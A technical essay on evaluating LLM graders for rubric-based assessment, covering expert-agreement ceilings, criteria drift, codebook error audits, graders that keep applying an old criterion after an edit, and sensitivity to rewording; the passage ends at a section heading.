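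The two physicians agree with each other 77.5% of the time. When they disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so its average agreement with individual physicians can be at most 77.5% + 22.5% ÷ 2, or about 89%. A grader can therefore outscore the physicians without having better medical judgment, by giving their shared verdict whenever they agree.

The published scores use *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, scored 0.709. Agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer and much smaller grader, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

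Disagreement between physicians caps the score a grader can achieve, and Borgohain and Mariathas think it mostly explains GPT-4.1's 0.709. But their own figures imply a higher cap. If every case had two physicians, 22.5% of cases were split and 77% of all verdicts were "met", a grader that matched every shared verdict would score about 0.80 by marking all the split cases "met" and about 0.86 by marking them all "not met". GPT-4.1 must therefore have contradicted the physicians on a fair number of cases where they agreed. Some of those agreements were surely luck, and a third physician would have broken them, so the true cap is lower than 0.86. But a grader's score on unanimous cases is still a better guide to its errors than its score on the whole set, and developers should report it separately.

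Graders with similar scores may also differ in strictness. On the HealthBench subset that uses only widely shared criteria, the Gemma grader's score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 6.4 points lower than the score OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

Differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points, so finding stricter or more lenient experts would hardly help. Missing information matters more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. For the cough criterion, this suggests telling experts what to assume when a user doesn't mention age or smoking. The improvement would be modest, because these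 categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their own verdicts.

Because agreement varies so much with the task, it is most useful to compare the grader with several experts applying the same edited criterion to the same cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026) also compares 82,500 verdicts from two separate groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly senior doctors, to test whether the labels depend on who supplied them. In the clinical reasoning benchmark with the three chief physicians, the grader is acceptable if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. A drawback of the second condition is that a smaller sample makes it easier to meet by widening the interval.

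Once a grader agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, further tuning may fit it to noise and personal bias in their labels. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) warns of this risk for educational texts when tuning pushes agreement past the limit set by the task's ambiguity.

### Criteria that change while people grade

Experts sometimes disagree with verdicts they gave an hour earlier. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this among nine software practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that drafts criteria, generates graders for them and checks the graders against the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. The sample task was to extract entity names from 100 tweets.

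Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several participants went back to change earlier marks. Another twice gave a bad mark to an acceptable output to stay consistent with earlier marks.

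People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading, a problem Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Their study was small and the task was new to everyone, so a long-established medical criterion would presumably drift less. However, an edit introduces wording that nobody has applied before, and the labels have to test that wording.

A later ethnographic study, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), describes a similar process in which developers showed domain experts chatbot outputs next to a model judge's ratings. The experts' criteria became more descriptive as they noticed where they disagreed with the judge. This is a good way to draft criteria but a bad way to collect test labels, because the experts have already seen the grader's ratings.

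The drift should happen in a practice round. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting mental-health crises, two experts labeled three rounds of 60 posts each and discussed their disagreements. After the second round, they recommended adding a label for child abuse. Two more experts joined only after the guidelines had settled. For an edited criterion, the practice responses should stay out of the held-out set because discussing them shaped the wording. If an expert's reading of the criterion changes during the real labeling, the expert has to review the earlier labels, since they were based on a different criterion.

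Clarifying a rubric's text doesn't always reduce disagreement. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), annotators disagreed about a credibility criterion because strict annotators accepted only verifiable proof, such as certifications and awards, while permissive ones also accepted cues in images. Domain experts split it into two narrower criteria. The criterion for verifiable proof isolated the clear cases, but the instability moved to other criteria.

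### Tracing an error to its source

Developers are tempted to reword a criterion until the grader agrees with the experts, so Tai and Li propose an audit that makes them find the cause of the disagreement first. They tested it on the credit-claiming codebook and on another that sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. The annotating model was Llama-3.3-70B, with its settings fixed throughout. For the violence codebook, they used 573 reports for diagnosis and held out another 1,045.

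The audit begins by screening for categories to review. A category qualifies if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between precision and recall and that gap is clearly not zero. In the violence codebook, the catch-all category "Other" qualified on the first criterion because its F1 was 0.40 and the next lowest was 0.60. "Government attack on civilians" qualified on the second because the model was usually right when it used the label but found only 46% of the cases.

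Next, the researchers locate the errors by tabulating the model's labels against the reference labels. The model correctly labeled 42% of the reports whose reference label was "Other" and mislabeled another 30% as "Assassination".

To *attribute* each pattern, a person reads five to ten of the affected texts beside the codebook. The four possible findings carry over easily to a grader:

| What the reviewer finds | Source of the error | Example under the new doctor criterion | What to do |
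|---|---|---|---|
| The text clearly supports the expert | Grader | It passes "worth showing to a doctor" | Work on the grader and leave the wording alone |
| The text clearly supports the grader, or similar cases have opposite labels | Label | An expert failed "book an appointment for this week" | Recheck the labels |
| The text is vague or contradictory, but the intended meaning is settled | Wording | "See a doctor soon", which the authors agreed to fail | Clarify the criterion |
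| Nobody has decided the point | Substance | "See a nurse this week" | Ask the authors to decide |

A codebook entry is revised only if the same fault in its wording recurs in most of the texts reviewed. Two entries in the violence codebook qualified. The definition of "Other" mostly described what the category was not, and the guidance for "Assassination" covered any body found with bullet wounds, even when nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. "Government attack on civilians" did not qualify because near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' hideouts had opposite reference labels, and rewording the category to match them would have been pointless.

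The researchers then revised the faulty entries one at a time and tested each version on the held-out set, but never used those results to change the wording. They specified what qualifies as "Other" and added a requirement of deliberate targeting to "Assassination".

| Category | Edited? | Held-out F1 before | Held-out F1 after | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | yes | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.031 to +0.185 |
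| Assassination | yes | 0.746 | 0.779 | −0.027 to +0.088 |
| Riot | no | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.005 to +0.090 |
| All twelve, averaged | | 0.731 | 0.734 | −0.011 to +0.017 |

"Riot" improved although nobody had edited its entry, because the model had been putting riots under the old "Other". An edit to one entry can change verdicts on another. The model's recall for "Government attack on civilians", also unedited, fell from 33% to 26% on the held-out set, but the labels in that category are inconsistent, so it is hard to say whether the model actually got worse. A grader that reads the whole rubric at once could presumably show the same effect, so developers should also check the criteria they didn't edit.

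The credit-claiming codebook gave conflicting guidance on statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do. One entry treated them as mere description, while other guidance allowed them to count as credit. A clarification made the label depend on whether the statement credited someone. This change raised held-out F1 for "sharing credit" from 0.589 to 0.653 and lowered it slightly for "merely describing".

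Tai and Li repeated the work with a second model, Gemma-4-31B. The violence revisions also helped Gemma, but the credit-claiming revision did not produce the same held-out gains. Gemma tended to treat shared credit as the speaker's own, so the researchers added a clarification for statements that credit both the speaker's government and the EU. This raised Gemma's held-out F1 for "sharing credit" by 0.044. The same clarification lowered Llama's F1 by 0.029 for "sharing credit", by 0.054 for "claiming credit" and by 0.035 on average over all four categories, because Llama, which didn't have Gemma's tendency, applied it too broadly. A team that changes both the wording and the grading model therefore can't assume that a revision tested on the old model will help the new one.

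On the 172 statements in the diagnosis sample, the clarification raised Llama's average by 0.024 and lowered Gemma's by 0.030, the reverse of the held-out results. Both intervals included zero, so this reversal may be noise, but a team without a held-out set would have had only these results and would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

In the audit, Tai and Li score every version against the same reference labels, which is reasonable because their revisions are meant to clarify the existing categories. But an edit that changes the requirement also changes the correct labels, so experts have to relabel the held-out set before the final test. Tai and Li note that even for a clarification, a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the labels better. As a stronger test, they suggest having people apply the old and new text independently.

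### Questions the rubric leaves open

When a rubric leaves a substantive question undecided, the gap is easy to miss because the grader usually returns a verdict anyway. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in comparisons between two responses in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. In their example, a student asks how to get to campus. Response A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while response B picks one option and stays within 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria. If the two criteria that A meets have weights of 0.35 each and the two that B meets have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. A rubric without weights supports neither result. The researchers use the term *silent value completion* for cases where a judge names a winner without stating the extra assumption needed to justify the choice.

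To rule out misreading of the responses, the researchers gave six open-weight models the correct result on each of five criteria. A response was to win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In a conflict, where each response was better on at least one criterion, the models had to answer that the case was undetermined, and the instructions banned deciding by majority. All six models judged every clear win and tie correctly, but on 1,345 conflicts they picked winners at rates from 9% for the best model to 81% for the worst. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, 577 choices stayed with the same response, and all of them followed the banned majority rule.

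Those models ran without step-by-step reasoning. Models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on similar inputs. But reasoning doesn't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, read actual responses under such a rubric, it failed to state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

When a rubric doesn't say how to weigh competing qualities, a grader may make that choice without reporting it. A weighted sum of separate verdicts avoids most of this problem because the developers have stated the weights. The risk remains with graders that give one overall score, and with single criteria that contain a trade-off, such as "conveys urgency but reassures the user". Agreement with experts may not reveal the problem, because an expert can make the same unreported choice. Experts and graders could report the gap if they were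 allowed to answer "the criterion doesn't settle this".

Pan, Xia and colleagues also found that a group's scores can be a poor substitute for one person's. They used human ratings to predict each rater's overall preference from that rater's own scores on the criteria, and got the direction wrong 0.6% of the time. When they used the other raters' average scores instead, with the same rule for combining them, the error rate rose to 28.8%. So if a rubric is meant to express a particular author's priorities, a panel's consensus may not reproduce them.

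### Matching verdicts with different reasons

A grader can reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinicians on whether answers to patients' questions left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that rule it out. A reward based on the model's verdict would train for that advice instead of the clinician's warning.

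These percentages are rough. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, compared the reasons using a few examples that two of the researchers had annotated by hand. For the HealthBench part of the data, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts by applying criteria that clinicians had written. The judges were also weak by current standards, and "incomplete" is an unusually broad criticism that can be made for many different reasons.

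A narrow criterion makes this problem less likely, but a grader can still reach the right label for the wrong reason. It might fail "a cough like this is worth showing to a doctor" because the tone seems too casual, and get credit for a correct must-change case without having applied the edit. Asking for reasons is an easy way to check for this. For the doctor criterion, the experts and the grader can each quote the words that state the time, or report that there are none.

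## Graders that keep applying the old criterion

When a grader still passes "a cough like this is worth showing to a doctor" after the edit, it could be applying the old standard for at least four reasons. The model may have learned in training to associate such phrases strongly with good medical advice. The criterion may have kept a short name, such as "appropriate referral", that fits the old meaning better than the new one. The prompt may contain worked examples labeled under the old rule. Or the developers may have fine-tuned the grader (adjusted its weights with further training) on cases labeled before the edit.

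The wrong verdicts look alike whatever the cause, but the repairs differ. Correcting an example takes a minute, while retraining a grader may require new labels for thousands of cases. To find the cause, developers can test one possible cause at a time and keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

### Ignoring the edit or grading badly

Before looking for a cause, developers should check that the grader is ignoring the edit and not just grading badly, since the two are easy to confuse. In the criterion-reversal experiment by Bagaria and colleagues, the full counts for responses written by a Gemma model and a Llama model suggest that the grader was grading badly. Most of its verdicts stayed the same after the reversal, which could be mistaken for a sign that it was still applying the old criterion.

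| Verdicts under the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One pass and one fail | 168 | 322 |
| Pass both times | 8 | 31 |
| Fail both times | 824 | 646 |

The verdicts fit a tendency to fail responses better than continued use of the old criterion. If the two criteria are exact opposites, every response meets one of them, so half of all verdicts should be passes. The grader passed about 9% for Gemma and 19% for Llama. A grader still applying the old criterion would also have repeated many of its passes, but this one repeated very few.

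Some of the double fails may be correct, because a criterion's opposite isn't always its negation. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the reversals. If "advises the user to see a doctor" becomes "advises the user not to see a doctor", then the response "Honey and rest usually help" fails both. A pair like this could pass the researchers' manual check, which looked for a reversed meaning.

The grader also did badly when the criterion stayed the same. In a companion test, Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. The grader judged both correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%. These figures imply that it judged about 60% of individual responses correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers sampled its verdicts at a temperature of 1.0, which adds randomness, and did not repeat identical prompts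 to measure run-to-run noise. The experiment is good evidence against using this 7-billion-parameter model as a grader, but little evidence of how a competent grader treats an edit.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) describe a test that separates the two problems better. They took a codebook for classifying political texts and added a note that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. Across the four combinations of original and edited codebook and document, a model should rule out the category only when both are edited, and it gets credit only if it answers all four correctly. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both did poorly on reports of political violence in Pakistan. Although the elephant condition is absurd, it changes what a category covers, as most rubric edits do.

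For the doctor criterion, each of the four prompts would pair either the old or the new wording with one of two responses, which are identical except that only one names a time. Only the prompt that pairs the new wording with the response that names no time should produce a fail. A grader that still applies the old wording gets only that prompt wrong, whereas a weak grader also makes mistakes on the other three.

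### Associations from training

A grader that nobody has fine-tuned or given examples has never seen the old criterion. If it seems to apply the old wording anyway, that is probably because the old wording matches the ordinary meaning of "advises the user to see a doctor". Edits that move a criterion away from ordinary usage therefore need more checking than edits that move it closer, which should take effect easily.

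Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this with toxic comments, which different datasets define differently. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar each explanation was to each dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs, after controlling for differences between datasets. Before an edit, developers could similarly ask the grader what counts as advice to see a doctor and check whether it mentions timing. This needs no labels, but with a correlation of 0.41, a grader could easily describe a concept well and still apply it badly.

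The models then labeled comments given only the concept's name, and again given definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts. The extra guidance corrected 34.8% of the original errors, including about half of those made at 60–70% reported confidence but only a fifth of those made above 90%. Some of the errors must be mistakes in the datasets' labels, so the models probably did somewhat better than these figures indicate.

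However, when the researchers substituted a narrow definition of hate speech from another dataset, the share of comments the models labeled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad definitions, it was up to 13 points too high. The models' average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so developers can't find verdicts that still follow the old criterion by looking for low confidence.

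How readily a grader adopts a new definition may also depend on the subject matter. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula et al., 2025) tested models with expert-written, perturbed and swapped definitions. The models often relied on what they had learned in training, particularly in general tasks, while explicit definitions helped more in specialized domains. So a criterion about drug dosages may be easier to redefine than one about politeness.

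To isolate this cause, developers can remove the examples and give the criterion a neutral name. They can then run the must-change cases twice, once with the new text and once with only a phrase such as "advice to see a doctor". If the verdicts match, the added words have no effect.

### The unchanged name

Halterman and Keith give "protest" as an example of a label with two definitions. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. Another widely used scheme for coding political events excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that relies on the word "protest" will apply the same standard to both.

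They propose two tests for this. One replaces the names with uninformative labels such as LABEL_1, and the other shuffles the names so that each has a different definition. Both of their models did worse under either change.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests on news reports of one political actor doing something to another. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters labeled 61% of the reports correctly with a short codebook. When the category names were uninformative, the F1 score was 0.57, so the models could evidently use the definitions alone. When the names were shuffled among the definitions, the score fell to 0.11. For example, when the codebook gave the definition of a threat the name "AID", a model still labeled a North Korean threat "THREATEN".

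The drop to 0.11 exaggerates the influence of names, because He and colleagues renamed the codebook's entries but left the original names in the instructions, some definitions and the sample output. The prompt therefore contradicted itself, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the contradiction from the effect of familiar names. Developers can easily make the same mistake, so after changing a criterion they should search the whole prompt for paraphrases of the old one.

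Mishra and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of this kind. They used three collections of political texts: news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. They moved every definition to a different label, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". They then recorded whether each of the model's answers matched the label that now had the right definition, matched the original label, matched some other label, or was invalid. The table gives average results for Mistral-7B over ten rearrangements of the definitions, with 1,000 documents per collection.

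| Texts | New label | Original label | Another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8 labels) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence (12 labels) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party platforms (49 labels) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

A model choosing at random among the eight protest labels would match the new label 12.5% of the time, so the new definitions had almost no effect on that collection. Protests were the only collection where the model mostly kept to the original labels, though. On the other two, its most common answer matched neither mapping, which suggests confusion more than continued use of the old codebook.

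The researchers also tried Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger than Mistral, on 200 documents from each collection with one rearrangement. On the violence reports, it gave the original label 45.0% of the time and the new label 24.5%, while Mistral gave the original 15.5% of the time and the new one 6.0% on the same documents. On the party platforms, Llama gave the original label 49.5% of the time and never gave the new one. Its answers were less scattered than Mistral's, but it still favored the original labels.

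Mishra and colleagues point out that their rearrangement changes which name goes with which category, but each category still covers the same texts, so it doesn't test whether a model can learn a new boundary. The edit to the doctor criterion moves a boundary and keeps the same name. A grader could fail the rearrangement test and still apply "and says how soon" correctly, because those words add a requirement without contradicting the name.

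In a smaller variant of their experiment, the researchers tested the effect of the label names. They swapped the definitions of just two labels, "protest" and "rally", and gave the models examples that still had the old labels. Measured against the swapped definitions, F1 was 0.22 for Mistral and 0.28 for Llama-3.3-70B. When they replaced the familiar names with neutral identifiers, it rose to 0.48 and 0.45. On the violence reports, where they swapped "assassination" and "terrorism", the same replacement added only about 0.03. Developers can run this test by changing "appropriate referral" to "criterion 7" and grading the must-change cases again. If the verdicts improve, the old name was the cause, and they may as well keep the neutral one.

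### Examples with old labels

Worked examples can influence a grader more than the definition they are supposed to illustrate. In the same two-label experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave the models the swapped definitions with no examples, with examples under their old labels, and with the same examples relabeled to match the new definitions. For each document, they used the 8 to 20 most similar training texts as examples. The table shows F1 scores against the new mapping.

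| Texts and model | No examples | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests, Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Violence, Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Violence, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Party platforms, Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Party platforms, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Relabeling the examples helped in every case. In half the rows, keeping the old examples was worse than having none. In the other half, the old examples still helped, probably because the researchers had swapped only two labels, so the examples for all the other categories remained correct. The two swapped labels covered about 87% of the protest reports but only 18% of the platform sentences.

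When the researchers gave every definition a new label, Mistral's F1 was about 0.02 with old examples and between 0.49 and 0.70 with relabeled ones. Even with relabeled examples, the models usually scored somewhat lower than they had under the original codebook.

Mishra and colleagues also kept the codebook's correct definitions but swapped the labels on the examples. Llama-3.3-70B then moved 79% of the violence reports it had placed in either of the two affected categories to the other one, in line with the mislabeled examples rather than the written definitions. The figure was 20% for protests and 9% for party platforms.

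One reason for this influence is that the labels on similar examples nearly reveal the correct answer. On the violence reports and party platforms, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without any language model reading the definitions, recovered 74–93% of the improvement that examples brought to Mistral.

A rubric with one or two fixed examples is a milder case. Those examples won't resemble every response, and Mishra and colleagues didn't test isolated mislabeled ones. Developers can easily repeat the experiment on a real rubric by grading the must-change cases with the examples unchanged, removed and relabeled. If the grader does better without the examples, the old labels are hurting its performance.

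### Weights trained on old labels

Fine-tuning a grader on expert labels often works well while the criterion stays the same. Halterman and Keith raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82 this way. But a model can improve its score by learning which texts received which labels, without getting any better at following the written definitions.

Mishra and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human labels from each of the three collections and repeating the rearrangement test. Under the original codebook, performance improved in all six combinations of model and collection. Under rearranged definitions, the fine-tuned models gave the original label more often in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. They followed the new definitions 3 to 4 points less often on the protest reports. Three other combinations showed no clear change,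 and only Llama on the party platforms improved, by 2 points. So fine-tuning mainly strengthened the old answers. To test whether fine-tuning is the cause in their own grader, developers can run the grader and the model it was fine-tuned from on the same edited prompt and the same must-change cases. If only the original model applies the edit, the training labels are the cause.

The moderation study *Case as Judge* offers a more realistic policy change. It uses 50,000 posts from the RedNotes platform, each labeled with one of four risk levels for hostility between men and women. Content-safety experts then introduced exemptions, such as one for posts that discuss an individual factually without generalizing to a gender. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts (20%), while the posts stayed the same. The figures below are averages over the four risk levels. The first three methods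 all use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Prompt without examples | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Prompt with old-labeled examples | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Vote among relabeled cases | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |

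The fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12 points and the prompted model about 4, but both results are about what they would have been if neither model had responded to the new policy. The prompted model's smaller drop may not mean that prompting adapts better, because the fine-tuned model started with a higher score. Suppose a model labels 77% of posts correctly and keeps every answer after the policy changes. On the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same, it is still right 77% of the time, which contributes about 62 points. On the rest, it can be right only where it was wrong before, which adds at most 5 more. Its accuracy would end up between 62% and 66%, and the fine-tuned model's precision and recall both ended up near 65%. The same calculation for a model that starts at 50% gives a range of 40% to 50%, and the prompted model finished at 46%. These comparisons are rough because precision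 and recall are not accuracy.

The researchers don't report whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels. They probably didn't, since they present avoiding retraining as an advantage of their own method. It is also unclear whether the prompts included the text of the new exemptions, which the prompted model would have needed to apply them. The study is therefore good evidence that an unchanged system becomes outdated when a policy changes, but weak evidence about which kind of system adapts better.

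*LPG* (2026), a study of models that check content against a written policy, used a simpler test. The researchers took unsafe samples and deleted only the rule that each one violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model specialized for this task, did so in 36%. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it shows that a specialized grader isn't necessarily more responsive to its rules.

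### How far the small-model results carry over

Most of these experiments used models that are much weaker than current graders, and the tests on newer models are less direct. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's score levels, so that a high number might mean poor quality, and converted the scores back afterward. It compared the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between two ordinary passes by the same grader. Across 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, no grader was fully immune to the reversal. Among the open models, the recent Gemma-4-31B was affected most, and the older GPT-4o-mini was affected even more on three benchmarks. A number on a scale, much like a name, has a usual meaning that the rubric may contradict.

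*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested whether models change their verdict when a rule changes. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.865. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each ran with and without an example, and five of those six configurations scored well below Llama. It would be surprising if the small model were really better, and the researchers don't claim that it is. They describe the task as confounded and call for a cleaner benchmark. By contrast, the Claude 5.5 graders that Asgari and colleagues used closely followed changes in a checklist's content.

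Model size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Casanova and colleagues' experiments, extra guidance corrected 44.2% of the errors made by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 31.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B. However, the Mistral model also abandoned more correct answers than the other models when given an unsuitable definition. Reasoning looks more promising. Besides the improvement in *LPG*, He and colleagues found that, with their longer codebook, step-by-step instructions raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.63 with uninformative labels and from 0.08 to 0.15 with shuffled names.

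None of these studies tests a definition swap or a criterion reversal on the strongest graders of late 2026, so the percentages above are a poor guide to how often such a grader would miss an edit. Names and associations from training will probably matter less as models get better at following instructions. But if the text requires a time and an old example passes a response without one, even a more capable grader has to choose which to follow, and it may treat the example as an authoritative interpretation of the text. The results for relabeling examples are therefore more likely to apply to stronger graders than the low scores on shuffled names are.

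### Remedies that researchers have tested

Giving a stale grader a longer definition has had mixed results. He et al. added examples, notes on boundaries and rules for confusing cases to their short codebook. F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.63 with the original labels, but fell from 0.57 to 0.52 with uninformative labels and from 0.11 to 0.08 with shuffled names. Casanova et al. instead gave models examples, then the definition, then an explicit request to reconsider. By the third turn, the models had corrected only 18.7% of their errors, and 8.5% of the confident ones.

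Relabeling has the best results so far. *Case as Judge* relies on it most, because a new post gets the most common label among up to 16 similar cases in the library, and no language model makes the final decision. With the affected cases relabeled, the system lost less than 2 points of precision and recall after the policy change. The library held 40,000 cases, so if the changes were evenly spread, relabeling took about 8,000 new labels, far more than developers would need to correct a few examples in a rubric. The precision of a rival system, which shows retrieved cases to a fine-tuned classifier, fell from 79.5% to 66.0%. Its library can also be edited, but the researchers don't make clear whether they updated it.

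Developers who need a fine-tuned grader can train it on many versions of the rules, so that it doesn't memorize any single version. The training data for *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model for text and images, pairs content with different versions of a policy and includes counterfactual labels, which change when the policy does. *BabelSafe* (2026) gives its guard model the relevant rules with each item. After a second stage of training added new rules, the model did equally well on old and new ones, with an F1 of 0.97 on basic queries for both. Because the model had trained on both sets, this result shows that it didn't forget the old rules, but not that it could apply a rule it had never seen.

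*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) sets a harder test for image moderation. It pairs the same image with two policies that require opposite decisions, and a model gets credit only if it decides correctly under both. Part of the benchmark uses policy definitions that the researchers kept out of training. After a rubric edit, a fine-tuned grader should be tested the same way, on must-change cases under both the old and new wordings, with a new criterion that was not in its training data.

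## Sensitivity to small changes in phrasing

An edit changes both the meaning and the wording of a criterion, and either change may shift a grader's verdicts. Many graders respond to rewording that leaves the meaning intact, and some barely respond to a change in meaning. If developers edit the doctor criterion and 14 of 200 verdicts change, they can't tell from that count alone whether the grader applied the new timing requirement or only reacted to the new wording.

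### Repeat, reword, edit

Three comparisons on the same responses help separate these causes. The developers first run the identical prompt twice to measure run-to-run noise. They then reword the criterion without changing its meaning, for example from "advises the user to see a doctor" to "recommends that the user see a doctor". Finally, they apply the real edit, which adds "and says how soon".

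*Excess sensitivity* is the rate of disagreement between two wordings with the same meaning, minus the rate of disagreement between repeats of the same prompt. Suppose the 200 cough responses give these results:

| Comparison | Verdicts that differ | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, run twice | 4 | 2% |
| Old criterion and its rewording | 14 | 7% |
| Old criterion and new criterion | 33 | 16.5% |

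Noise and wording together change 7% of verdicts, and noise alone changes 2%, so excess sensitivity is 5 percentage points, or 10 verdicts in 200. The edit changed 33 verdicts. If noise and wording changed 7% of the 180 must-hold cases, they explain about 13 of those changes, and the remaining 20 equal the number of must-change cases. A grader that had applied the edit would produce roughly this result. If the edit had changed only about 14 verdicts (7% of 200), it would have had no more effect than a meaningless rewording. Small differences between such counts may be chance, and the counts don't replace expert labels.

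The comparison works only if the rewording keeps the meaning. "Tells the user to see a doctor" would be a poor choice, because a response that says "a cough like this is worth showing to a doctor" advises a visit without quite telling the user to make one. The rewording should also be about as large as the edit. The real edit adds four words, so rewriting the whole sentence would probably exaggerate the effect of wording. Rewording the new criterion is also useful, because the grader will use that version in training.

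### How noise can hide the effect of wording

A little algebra shows what excess sensitivity measures. Suppose a grader passes a given response with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other. Two runs with the first wording disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs with the second disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run with each wording disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from this leaves

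excess sensitivity = (*p* − *q*)²

which the developers then average over all responses. If a rewording turns a certain pass into a certain fail, the excess for that response is 1. If it lowers the chance of a pass from 80% to 50%, the excess is only 0.09, although the response has lost more than a third of its chance of earning the reward. A noisy grader can therefore seem less sensitive to wording than it is. The formula also requires repeats under both wordings. With repeats of only one, the difference can even come out negative.

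*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in two setups, scoring the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. When the researchers called the model directly, it repeated its scores 99.8% of the time under the same instruction and gave the same score under a reworded one 79.2% of the time, a gap of 20.6 points. When they ran it inside an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of 50 and didn't let them control the model's randomness, the two figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%. The gap shrank to 12.4 points even though the scores had become much less stable. The researchers don't interpret the gap when a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Developers should report the repeat rate alongside the gap and measure both with the settings they use in training.

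A grader's verdicts can vary a good deal between repeated runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. At a temperature of 1, 13.6% of verdicts on average differed from the most common one for the task. At a temperature of 0, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so some of these differences probably come from answer order, which can't affect a grader that checks one response against one criterion.

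The noise was concentrated in about half the tasks, where the rate averaged 23.6%, compared with 2.9% in the rest. One repeat per response is enough to estimate the average noise over a large test set, but not to find the grader's usual verdict on a boundary case. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs.

### How many verdicts a rewording changes

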